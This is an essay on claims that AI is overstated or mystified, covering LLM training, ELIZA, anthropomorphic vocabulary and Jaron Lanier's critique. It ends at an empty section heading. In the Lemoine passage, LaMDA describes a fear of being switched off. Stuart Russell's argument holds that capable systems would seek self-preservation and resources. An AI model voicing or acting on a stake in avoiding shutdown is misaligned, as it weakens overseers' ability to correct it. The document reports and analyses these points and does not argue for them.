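# Arguments that machine intelligence is overstated or mystified, and the case for extrapolating from large language models

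## What a language model is, and what is inferred from it

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. It first learns to predict the next piece of a text, and is then usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Since ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, people have drawn large conclusions from what the models do, and critics have made two complaints about those conclusions. The first is that talk of machine minds is mystifying, because it makes an ordinary program seem to think and hides the people whose writing and labour went into it. The second is about extrapolating from what these systems have done to what they will do. Enthusiasts expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches people across most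 kinds of mental work, and some expect superintelligence, which would far exceed people at nearly all of it.

The current debate had taken shape by the spring of 2023. When OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, researchers at Microsoft announced that it showed "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that such models were nowhere close to AGI, and doubted that they understood anything. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, published in The New Atlantis, recounts this exchange and likens AI to a Rorschach test. Both sides appeal to facts about how the models work, which this section describes first.

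### Predicting the next token

Before a model can process a text, software splits it into tokens, which are common whole words or fragments of rarer ones. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives the example of "highest", which becomes "high" and "est". One standard method starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to lecture slides from UT Austin.

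Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Take the prompt "She put the kettle on the", with three candidate words and figures invented for illustration:

| Next word | Probability | Penalty if the text really continues this way |
|---|---|---|
| stove | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| table | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| roof | 0.01 | 4.61 |

All the other tokens share the remaining 0.14. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a confident wrong guess costs a great deal. In pretraining, the first training stage, the text itself supplies the right answer. If the document went on with "table", the penalty is 1.20, and the training procedure nudges the model's numbers so that "table" would have scored a little higher and its rivals a little lower. Nobody has to label anything. The procedure repeats this step tens of trillions of times, by the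 count in *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026), an essay for general readers. (The average penalty is the "prediction error" in scaling laws, the formulas for how that error falls as models and their training grow.)

The model generates text in a loop. Software draws one token from the probabilities, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model. Because the draw is partly random, the same question can get different answers.

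Older programs also predicted words, by counting. A trigram model predicts the next word from how often each possible word followed the previous two in its collection of texts. It assigns probability zero to any sequence that does not appear in those texts, and such gaps are far more common with longer sequences. Neural networks avoid this problem by turning each token into a long list of numbers. Words with similar uses have similar lists, so what the model learns about one carries over to the other. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, in Stephen Wolfram Writings (2023), explained ChatGPT as doing something like the old counting, except that it looks for text that matches "in meaning" rather than letter for letter. Much of the critics' disagreement is over whether "meaning" is the right word.

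### What the later training rewards

A base model, which has only been through pretraining, continues text instead of answering questions. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2026), in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, installed GPT-2, an old and weak OpenAI model, and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued as if in mid-sentence, with an invented passage about a president who resigned under fire. This was a reasonable prediction, since on the web a fragment like that often precedes more prose and not a name. Developers therefore train the model further, on examples of instructions with good responses and on people's ratings of its answers. The psychologist Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that this later training changes the same numbers that store the model's knowledge and skills, so it cannot be removed like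 a filter to leave a neutral core.

Then comes reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model tries a problem, an automatic check accepts or rejects the answer, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described the procedure in detail. Its model wrote 16 attempts at each question. For mathematics the check compared the final answer with the known one, and for programming it could run the code against test cases. Each attempt then received a score relative to its group:

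score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of 16 attempts are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting, which this example leaves out, but did not grade the reasoning that came before the answer. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The model's answers also grew much longer, and it went back over its own steps more often.

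The claim that a language model "just predicts the next word" is a fair description of pretraining. It also fits the output format, since even the most heavily trained model still produces one token at a time from a list of probabilities. A reader who objected to Piper's article on this ground had a point, because later training shifts the predictions without replacing the predictor. But reinforcement learning changes what "predict" means. It raises the probability of tokens that led to accepted answers, so the probabilities no longer estimate how some human document continues, and there may be no document whose next word the model could get right or wrong.

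The token format by itself rules out very little. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, compares tokens to the ones and zeros of an image file, which can encode a red flower. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander makes a related point about training, that the pressure that shaped a system is distinct from the process inside it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet someone working through a sum is not thinking about sex. That seems right, and it means that "only predicts" does not follow from "trained to predict". But showing that anything like thought goes on inside a model would take separate evidence.

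Informed people disagree about how much the later training adds. Piper credits it with almost all the intelligent behaviour that users see. Byrnes (2026), who works on AI safety, holds nearly the reverse in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, arguing that reinforcement learning matters but imitation of human text contributes far more. The AI researcher Yann LeCun once described reinforcement learning as only the cherry on the cake, a comparison that *How did large language models get that way?* judges out of date by 2025 or 2026. In December 2025 Andrej Karpathy, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), called training on checkable tasks the new major stage.

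*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a small open model's success rate on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. The researchers then had the untrained model write the solutions, substituting the trained model's preferred token only where the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4 percent of positions, recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Forcing the untrained model to begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35 percent of the gain. These results suggest that the training changed a few token choices and left most of the writing alone, though a small model may not be a good guide to the largest ones.

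However, a few decisions can matter enormously. Byrnes imagines a problem that takes 20 correct steps in a row. A model with a 10 percent chance of getting each step right will solve it once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is effectively never. At 95 percent, it will succeed about 36 percent of the time, without having learned any step it could not already take. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) supports the same point with a more artificial task, in which a network had to work out whether a string of 50 bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. Prediction followed by reinforcement learning did better than prediction alone. Piper and Byrnes may disagree less than they seem to, since she is judging usable performance and he is mostly concerned with where the content came from.

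Whether a model's abilities come from imitation or from reinforcement learning still matters for forecasts. Byrnes argues that imitation should produce competence where people have left plenty of text and concepts to learn from, and reinforcement learning where a machine can check the answer. Debugging software meets both conditions, and models are very good at it. Byrnes considers it an open question whether checkable rewards alone could take a model far beyond anything people have thought about.

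### Models with tools

Much of what people now call AI is a language model running as an agent. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent as a model plus a harness, which is ordinary code wrapped around the model. The harness puts the task and a description of the available tools into the prompt. If the text the model writes contains a command, such as a web search or a program to run, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This loop can run for a long time without human involvement.

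Piper gives the example of a video game she was modifying with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. When the game crashed, she told the agent that a screenshot of the error was on her desktop. It found the newest screenshot, read the message, changed the code and reported that it had fixed the fault, and the game then ran. One of her readers used a Claude model in a different harness to add a feature to his project. The model added the feature but also introduced several bugs, some of them subtle, and he thought it had left him no better off overall.

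Tools can change results substantially without any change to the model. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected a language model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions. Models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A claim about what "the model" can or cannot do is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the harness and the tools. This also applies to claims about time horizons, which measure the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate.

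As of autumn 2026, the strongest models carry out long programming jobs with little supervision and have produced new results on open mathematical conjectures, including the unit distance conjecture, which Byrnes discusses. Standard knowledge tests have little left to measure. In their October 2026 textbook, van Duijn and colleagues report that even models of the GPT-5.2 generation, by then well behind the best, consistently scored above 85 to 90 percent and beat human experts. However, they warn that rewording a request, or just reordering its words, can change the answer, and they list hallucination, the fluent invention of facts, among the field's unsolved problems. They also urge caution about the test scores, because pretraining takes in so much of the internet that it may include the test questions, and developers often do not disclose their sources.

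### Four claims that people run together

From abilities like these, people infer at least four different things:

1. Current models are intelligent.
2. They understand what they write, or are conscious.
3. Their progress will continue.
4. That progress leads to superintelligence.

Two of these claims are about what models are now and two are about what they will become, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. For example, a steep trend in test scores cannot establish whether a model is conscious, and an argument about the meaning of "understand" is not a basis for predicting what next year's models will be able to do.

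It is quite possible to accept one claim and reject its neighbour. Lin grants that current models show substantial competence, and even a "functional understanding", by which he means the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks. He denies that they have human-like understanding or conscious experience. (Claim 2 thus contains two questions, and some people answer yes to the first and no to the second.)

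Piper thinks it is obtuse to say that Claude is not smart in any recognisable sense. But she does not think that rejecting this view commits anyone to a forecast. She sees reasons to expect that AI will wipe out most white-collar work within five years, and reasons to expect no dramatic effect on employment. One of her readers shared her impatience with the slogan that models are "stochastic parrots" that merely stitch words together, but was equally impatient with people who treat its refutation as proof that superintelligence is five or ten years away.

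One can also be unimpressed by current AI and still expect a great deal from it later. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* infers from the effort companies put into building training tasks and collecting expert demonstrations by hand that the models still lack the core capacity for learning that a real AGI would need. The essay still expects AGI, but slightly later than before.

Byrnes treats the last two claims separately. He expects companies to use reinforcement learning increasingly, because it works. But he also states, without defending it, his opinion that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models cannot, "not now and not ever". He is confident that future language models could not invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy. He is less sure that they could not wipe out humanity, though he thinks a different kind of AI, closer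 in design to the brain, is the more likely and more frightening danger.

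## How words and appearances make a program seem to have a mind

People often go from "the model wrote a good answer" to "the model understands" without noticing that they have made an inference. Critics have been describing how this happens since the 1960s. A program produces fluent text, and somebody, often its maker, describes it with a word from human psychology, such as "reads" or "thinks". The user, who until recently had conversed only with people, assumes the program has the knowledge and intentions that normally lie behind such text. Then someone makes a claim that depends on this assumption, for example that the program could do a therapist's job.

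If the critics are right about why people believe in machine minds, one common kind of evidence for such minds is weak. That doesn't show that machines lack minds, since a belief with a bad cause can still be true.

### ELIZA and what its users supplied

The standard example is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. A user typed a sentence and ELIZA printed a reply. As Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA*, the program searched the sentence for keywords and tried the templates that belonged to each. One template was

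(0 YOU 0 ME)

where each 0 stands for any number of words. The sentence "It seems that you hate me" fits it, and splits into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The matching rule for the reply was

(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

where the 3 marks the place for the third part. So ELIZA printed "What makes you think I hate you". It would have done equally well with "It seems that you zorble me".

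Weizenbaum ranked some keywords above others. "I know everybody laughed at me" contains both "I" and "everybody", and he ranked "everybody" higher because people who talk in universals usually have someone specific in mind. ELIZA could therefore reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". If a sentence had no keyword, the program printed a filler such as "Please go on", or reused a phrase from earlier in the conversation. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50 keywords.

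Weizenbaum also chose a setting that helped ELIZA seem to understand. Its best-known script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who turns patients' statements back to them as questions. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", she assumes that he has a reason for asking, and it does not occur to her that he might know nothing about boats. Weizenbaum argued that users themselves supplied the knowledge and insight they credited to ELIZA. Some of them, he reported in *ELIZA*, were very hard to convince that the program was not human. He saw a danger in this because people were increasingly basing important decisions on computer output.

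In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) recounts that Joseph Weizenbaum had expected anyone who saw the rules of his program ELIZA to realise that it understood nothing. Instead, his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private, and psychologists spoke excitedly of using it to make therapy more widely available. These reactions disturbed him. His conclusion in 1976 was more moral than technical. He granted that computers *can* make judicial decisions or psychiatric judgments, since they can at least flip coins, but he thought people ought not to give them such tasks because nobody knew how to make a computer wise.

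The "ELIZA effect" is now the usual name for the tendency to credit fluent programs with understanding. Bender explains it with a finding from linguistics. Readers interpret a text by working out what its writer, given their beliefs and audience, must have been trying to say, not just by decoding the words. This requires imagining the writer's mind, which readers do automatically, even when a machine produced the text.

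This explanation of the impression seems good. It also implies that people would have the impression whether or not there was a mind behind the text, so the feeling of talking to somebody is poor evidence either way. Bender goes further and writes of a mind "that isn't there". That claim needs a separate premise, that language models, like ELIZA, manipulate only the forms of language (the view behind the phrase "stochastic parrots").

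Weizenbaum himself offered a stricter test than conversation. He wrote that the crucial sign of understanding is the ability to draw valid conclusions from what one is told. ELIZA could not do this, because it discarded almost everything the user typed. A model that solves competition mathematics can, at least in mathematics. We can therefore learn more from ELIZA about the people who use today's models than about the models themselves.

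### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told the Washington Post that LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, was sentient. He had been testing whether it produced hateful or discriminatory language. In the transcript he released, he asks the model whether he is right to assume that it would like more people at Google to know it is sentient. The reply agrees and describes the model as a person. Another reply describes a fear of being switched off. Google reviewed the claim and said the evidence did not support it. The company put Lemoine on leave and dismissed him that July.

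Lemoine's question suggested its own answer, and a model that has learned to continue conversations plausibly would tend to agree with it. When the Post's reporter, Nitasha Tiku, asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine said this was because she had never treated it like a person, so it assumed she wanted a robot. But if the model describes itself in whatever way the questioner seems to want, its descriptions can't support either Lemoine's position or Google's. Such transcripts cannot settle whether any machine could be conscious.

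Lemoine's case is also evidence against Weizenbaum's early hope that people would stop seeing a mind in a program once its workings were explained to them. Lemoine worked on these systems and knew far more about them than Weizenbaum's secretary knew about ELIZA.

### A routine called UNDERSTAND

Even without conversing with a program, experts can mislead themselves by the names they give its parts. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticized his colleagues for this. A routine's name doesn't change how the computer runs it. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces a passage in which McDermott wrote that a researcher who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND is begging the question "until proven innocent". McDermott said the researcher should instead call it G0034 and see whether he can still convince anybody that it implements some part of understanding.

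McDermott called such labels "wishful mnemonics". Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* repeats one of his examples, a program that stored the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking a node called HAPPINESS to another called STATE-OF-MIND. If we rename the second node G1073, the program now records that happiness is a G1073, which is much less impressive. HAPPINESS is also only a label, with nothing inside the node. McDermott left open the possibility that a program might understand something, and a program could pass his test if the evidence came from what the routine did.

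The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, extended the complaint to tests. Researchers name a benchmark after the skill they hope it measures, such as reading or question answering. When a program outscores people on a reading benchmark, journalists write headlines saying that computers are getting better than humans at reading, though the program may fall far short of what people do when they read. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, describes a similar mistake in ordinary talk. People naturally say that a program that extracts information from texts is "reading" them, and then naturally assume, without checking, that it does something close to human reading.

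Today's models have wishful mnemonics too. Some come with a setting called "enable thinking", which makes them write more text before they answer. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), the philosophers Travis LaCroix and Fintan Mallory and the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni trace this vocabulary to a well-known paper on "chain-of-thought" prompting by Wei and colleagues. Wei and colleagues wrote in their title that the method elicits reasoning, but in the text they left open whether the network was actually reasoning.

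If we applied McDermott's test and renamed the setting G0034, the gains that DeepSeek's model made as its answers grew longer would be the same. But the original name also suggests that the extra text records how the model reached its answer. Someone would have to compare the text with the model's computation to establish that.

### Terms with two meanings

LaCroix and colleagues think that this double use of words is widespread and that it pays. A polysemous word has several related meanings. They call polysemy "strategic" when a speaker benefits from having different audiences take a word differently, or from being able to deny one of its meanings. For the version they find in AI they coin "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslighting": using a technically redefined term to call up its familiar meaning while keeping the technical definition as a retreat. Four of their examples are:

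| Term | Familiar meaning | Technical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A vivid perception of something that is not there | An output that is false or made up |
| Introspection | Looking into one's own mind | A model correctly reports a fact about itself that a stronger model cannot recover, even with access to the first model's training data |
| Alignment | Moral harmony with human values | Success on a narrow stand-in, such as a reward fitted to people's preferences |
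| Agent | Someone with intentions, who can be to blame | A program that maps inputs to outputs, often in a loop |

Words like "introspect" can mislead people even when the speaker doesn't intend to deceive. LaCroix and colleagues hold researchers and companies responsible for misunderstandings they could foresee, and argue that putting the word in scare quotes, or saying in a footnote that its ordinary meaning isn't intended, does not remove that responsibility. They also describe incentives to keep using such words. A striking term helps a paper look novel, helps a product stand out, and gives journalists a headline.

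The critics' own history of the word "hallucination" fits poorly with the idea that such terms are mainly marketing. In 1982, text-processing researchers used it to describe a defect in their system, which produced complete misreadings without warning. They thought it would be better if the system produced nothing. The word still makes the defect sound like a lapse in a mind that otherwise perceives things correctly, as the critics argue. The theory does not depend on anybody's motives, so it depends heavily on whether audiences really are misled.

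Bender makes a related case against the term "artificial intelligence". John McCarthy and three colleagues used it in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They needed one name for a mixed set of problems that would appeal to a funder and set their work apart from Norbert Wiener's field of cybernetics. The term now covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play Go, transcribe speech, recommend products, match photographs of faces and generate text. Bender argues that the shared name makes these programs look like one technology that can do all these tasks, and therefore seems to learn as flexibly as a person. A convincing chatbot then lends credibility to products that have little to do with it, including software that supposedly detects criminals from their faces. She cites an estimate that global investment in AI reached $252.3 billion in 2024.

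She declines to define "AI" because the obvious definitions fail. A definition that covers any machine able to do something only people could do before would once have included the pocket calculator, while one that requires a machine to do everything people can do may not include anything yet.

Bender's claim that these are all separate, purpose-built systems is right about a protein program and a chatbot. It is less convincing about language models, because one set of trained numbers can translate a letter, write a program and answer a medical question, so the impression of a single flexible system has some basis in the engineering. Bender adds that the label hides the human work behind the products, as the computer scientist Jaron Lanier has also argued.

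### Success that nobody can explain

Weizenbaum thought that a program loses its magic once an observer can say "I could have written that". Nobody can say this about a neural network, because nobody wrote the numbers that determine what it does. *Enchanted Determinism*, by Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford (2020), studies how people talk about such systems. The title refers to a way of talking that presents deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, as magical and beyond present science, yet also as so accurate that it reveals what people are really like. Campolo and Crawford are describing what happens when a system succeeds, not simply complaining about products that fail.

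One of Campolo and Crawford's cases is AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A reporter for Wired called one of its moves beautiful and saw in it the "rather mysterious talents" of modern AI. They reply that the program was doing mathematical optimisation on a scale no human player could match.

Their more troubling case is a 2018 study in which Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski tried to infer sexual orientation from faces. Wang and Kosinski took photographs from a dating site, where users had stated their orientation, and kept only white faces. A neural network turned each face into 4,096 scores, and a simpler statistical model classified people from the scores:

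| | Men's faces | Women's faces |
|---|---|---|
| Computer model | 81% correct | 71% correct |
| Human judges | 61% correct | 54% correct |

Wang and Kosinski concluded that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive or interpret. They also said the results were consistent with a theory that hormones before birth influence orientation. Campolo and Crawford object that the study used accuracy figures in place of an explanation. Neural networks often pick up accidental patterns, such as the backgrounds of pictures, and outperforming a group of online workers reveals little about human abilities in general. If people treat such a system as both always right and impossible to explain, those it classifies cannot argue with it, and its makers can say they could not have known.

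However, researchers do not fully understand why deep learning works. Campolo and Crawford themselves quote Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, saying that its success is still partly "a kind of magic". They also quote technical papers in which researchers admit that theory lags behind results. This gap in understanding has practical effects. In one well-known demonstration, a change too slight for people to see made an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon with high confidence.

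Bender is more suspicious of developers who call their models' "capabilities" mysterious. She points out that these capabilities are extrapolations from scores on a limited set of tests, so the mystery may lie partly in how people interpret the scores. That is a fair warning about any particular ability, but engineers still usually cannot say why a network's billions of numbers produce one answer rather than another, even though they know exactly how they trained it and what arithmetic it performs. They can admit this without suggesting that the answer comes from a superhuman mind, and a company can still account for the data it used, the tests it ran and its decision to sell the product.

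### Whether the wording changes what people think

Bender and three colleagues tested part of the critics' account in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024). They wrote short pitches for 16 fictional products in eight pairs, such as two drones or two legal advisers, and gave each product a human-like description and a plain one. The 954 participants saw one product of each pair in human-like wording and the other in plain wording, assigned at random. They then answered one or both of two questions: which product they would trust more for their own use, and which they thought would give users better output.

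Participants were only barely more likely to favour whichever product had the human-like description. On personal trust, they chose the human-like description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times (51 percent to 49), a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.14). The result for better output was almost the same.

People preferred the human-like wording for recommendation systems and personal assistants (p = 0.004 for each pair), but for legal advisers it helped one product and hurt the other. With so many comparisons, a few would look significant by chance, though the preference for human-like wording for assistants appeared in both rounds of the experiment. Participants also had to choose one product from each pair, so their choices did not always indicate trust. Some explained that they distrusted both products and had picked the one that seemed less bad.

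Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, measured opinions about AI instead of trust. Their 815 American participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Four groups read edited articles about either language models or recommendation systems, in either a human-like or a plain version. One human-like passage said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", where the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read unedited articles about the dangers of AI.

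Hou and colleagues tracked 13 measures, including who is to blame for harm, whether people will lose control of AI and whether it will replace doctors. They analysed them with Bayes factors, which measure how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. With both technologies combined, the data favoured the hypothesis that wording made no difference for 12 measures and were inconclusive for the last. For language models alone, the data favoured no difference for seven measures, were inconclusive for five, and gave weak evidence of an effect for one, on how AI will compare with human teachers.

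After reading the articles on danger, participants viewed AI's effect on society more negatively (with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing. An article's content seems to affect readers' views much more than whether it says "think".

These findings count against the idea that a few mental words quickly inflate a reader's opinion of AI, but, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show what years of such language might do. They also bear only indirectly on two of the critics' other arguments. Both versions of the passage above included the models' "runaway success" and the statement that nobody fully understands them, so even the plain version mixed power and mystery in the way that worries Campolo and Crawford. Neither experiment let anyone talk to a chatbot that calls itself "I", whereas talking to ELIZA was enough to convince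 Weizenbaum's users that it understood.

### The case for keeping some mental words

Some of the disputed words have testable definitions. In a widely used 1997 textbook, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell wrote that a program learns if its performance at some task, by some measure, improves with experience. By this definition, ELIZA on its own learned nothing from its conversations, whereas DeepSeek's model learned to solve competition problems. The technical sense of introspection in the table above is also testable, and a model can fail the test. LaCroix and colleagues accept that sciences normally start with everyday words and make them more precise, but they worry about what happens when those words are used outside the science. Their example is "fitness" in Darwin's theory, which people outside biology put to terrible use.

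Borrowed words can also lead to discoveries. LaCroix and colleagues describe how "reward" passed from the study of animal behaviour into computer science, where it shaped methods for teaching programs to predict future rewards. Neuroscientists then used those methods to explain the firing of dopamine cells in the brain as a signal of the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got. The connection would have been harder to see if computer scientists had given the quantity an arbitrary label such as G0034.

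Mental words are also useful because they often best help people predict behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a person playing against a chess computer does better to ask what it is trying to achieve than to study its circuits. LaCroix and colleagues accurately describe an "agentic" system as simply a loop of calls to a model and its tools, but this description fits an agent that repairs a program as well as one that wrecks it, so it doesn't help predict which will happen. The easiest way to predict that Kelsey Piper's programming agent would open the newest screenshot on her desktop was to suppose that it was looking for the error that had crashed her game.

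Predictions based on describing a program as if it had a mind fail in unusual conditions. Saying that an image classifier "sees a panda" helps predict what it will do with ordinary photographs, but is misleading when someone has altered the pixels to cause an error. Anticipating that failure requires describing the classifier as a function that converts pixel values into labels.

But mundane descriptions can also mislead. Campolo and Crawford attribute AlphaGo's surprising moves to its training on a huge collection of past games. Yet DeepMind's engineers found that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing its most famous move at about one in 10,000, so patterns in past games would have counted against the move. AlphaGo found it by searching ahead, guided by what it had learned from games against itself.

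## The charge that AI is a substitute religion that hides human work

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who pioneered virtual reality and has worked at Microsoft since 2006, objects to the story that AI is a new kind of being, while other critics of AI's vocabulary mostly object to particular words. He makes two complaints, and someone could accept either without the other. He thinks that many technologists gave up traditional religion and then rebuilt parts of it around computers. He also thinks the story does economic harm, because people who believe it overlook the millions of people whose work AI runs on.

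### Belief in a coming machine being

In *The Myth Of AI*, a talk published by the website Edge, Lanier (2014) responded to warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. He thought that people who welcome a takeover by machines and people who dread one share a belief that resembles traditional religion. Both expect an end of days, often called the singularity, when a machine will surpass people and soon gain supreme power, and both regard this machine with the terrified awe that others have felt for a god. Lanier said the belief also has a priesthood. People once built pyramids supposedly for a deity but in practice for an elite. Similarly, he said, people now supply data supposedly to help "the AI", while most of the money goes to whoever runs the biggest computers.

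Lanier loved working on AI algorithms and had been chief scientist of a company whose face-recognition technology Google bought, but he thought the mythology around them made people worse at engineering. Every few years researchers promise too much, funding collapses in an "AI winter", and careers end. Users also defer to programs that nobody has shown to be good. A system that recommends books, for example, learns from the choices of people who have already seen its recommendations. Without a comparison group of people who haven't seen them, nobody can tell how much the system has measured people's tastes and how much it has shaped them.

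Lanier also thought that fear of AI distracts people from more ordinary dangers. Suppose somebody works out how to print cheap assassination drones, and either terrorists or an AI program sends them out. The victims die in both cases, so he argued that society should worry about the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world, and work out how to stop such drones from spreading.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, replied in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) that Lanier's argument was like saying that humans rule the planet because of our actuators and not our intelligence. The reply seems right. Lanier's example makes intelligence look unimportant by stipulating that the terrorists and the program do the same thing. But the worry is that a more intelligent attacker would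 do something different, such as finding a way around the defences.

Stuart Russell also replied on Edge. He worried that machines would become very good at making decisions in pursuit of a badly specified goal, not that they would become conscious or evil. If a system controls many variables and its goal includes only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a program designed to deliver parcels as fast as possible could create constant noise and deprive drivers of sleep if its goal didn't account for either. He added that a sufficiently capable system would try to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both would help with almost any task. MIRI gave the same answer to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had accused people who fear AI of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

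This argument may be wrong, but it does not depend on awe or on a machine god. MIRI also did not hold some of the views that contributors to the Edge discussion attacked. The physicist Lee Smolin thought the case for worry rested on Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a computer chip. MIRI denied this and pointed to a survey in which the median answer among the most-cited AI scientists was a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2050. MIRI's own researchers thought later dates deserved more weight.

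A forecast can have a religious shape and still be true. An astronomer who finds an asteroid heading for Earth also predicts an end of days. Russell's example was atomic energy. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "the merest moonshine", and by one account Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. But that is one well-chosen case, and plenty of dismissals have turned out to be right. In Digital Liturgies' *About that viral AI article* (2026), a 37-year-old blogger writes that for most of his adult life people have told him daily that the next election will decide everything, and that they make the same predictions four years later. The long record of failed apocalyptic predictions is a good reason to ask for evidence for a new one, but it doesn't show whether that evidence is good.

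### The people behind the machine

Lanier's main example of hidden work is translation. Researchers tried and failed for about three decades to write a compact program that could translate using two dictionaries. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere succeeded by matching phrases in new documents with a huge collection of existing human translations. Slang and current events change, so machine translation companies need fresh examples every day. They collect these from millions of translators, who mostly don't know about it and receive nothing, while their pay and prospects decline.

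Lanier rejected the common reply that protecting translators would be like preserving the buggy-whip industry. He said translators are in the opposite position, because the service still needs their work. He also rejected the argument that free services repay them. He compared someone who lives on informal benefits to a musician who has to play a gig every day and earns nothing when a child is ill. Savings, property and regular employment exist to protect people from such insecurity.

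After ChatGPT appeared, Lanier (2023) extended the argument to language models in "Oy, A.I.", an essay for the Jewish magazine Tablet. He wrote that "there is no AI" and called what goes by that name "a mystification" that hides a new kind of social collaboration made possible by computers. He compared AI to the golden calf in the Bible. As he reads the story, the Israelites' mistake was to worship the calf even though they had just made it themselves. He contrasted AI with the Talmud, which combines comments by generations of scholars in a layout that identifies each commentator. He saw no reason why software couldn't also combine people's work without hiding them.

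In The New Yorker that April, Lanier described GPT-4 as something like a larger Wikipedia mashed together with statistics, and asked readers to treat it as a tool, not a creature. He proposed "data dignity", in which software would identify the human contributions that most influenced a given output. Tracing a chatbot's strange threats this way might reveal that it was parodying a soap opera. Contributors who wanted recognition would get it. In "some versions of the idea", Lanier wrote, they could also get paid, and technology companies would earn fees for arranging this.

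Some of this tracing is possible. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, point out that anyone with enough access to a model and its training texts can trace connections from an output back to particular sources, roughly by estimating how much less probable the output would have been without a given document. Paying the people behind those sources looks harder, because while a distinctive drawing style might lead back to one artist, an ordinary paragraph about the weather may owe a tiny amount to each of several million people.

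Lanier isn't always clear about whether "there is no AI" is a factual claim or advice. In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, he called his argument pragmatic. He said his description of the models was "equally valid" to the alternative but gave people more to do. He declined to sign that year's open letter calling for a pause in AI development because it treated the technology as an alien entity, which he didn't see how anyone could regulate. He preferred the example of the Boeing 737 Max, whose crashes he blamed on how Boeing sold and documented a piece of flight software and trained pilots to use it. When the interviewer, Florence Read, asked whether this was just comforting rhetoric, Lanier answered that the mystical version was the comfortable one because it let people sit back and admire their own inventions.

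If both descriptions are equally valid, choosing the more useful one cannot show that the models lack intelligence. In the same interview, Lanier also made a factual claim, that the models contain no representation of ideas or meaning, but that would need evidence about what happens inside them. His view does not imply that AI is safe, and he told Read that people could "confuse ourselves into extinction with our own code".

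He still holds this position. *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* (Boran, 2026) reports that he recently told the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson that anyone who opened the "black box" of a language model would find only people, in the form of their data and work. He thinks admitting this would make problems such as hallucination tractable. It would certainly help when a model has copied somebody's mistake, though less when a model invents a book that no source mentions.

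### Models as cultural technologies

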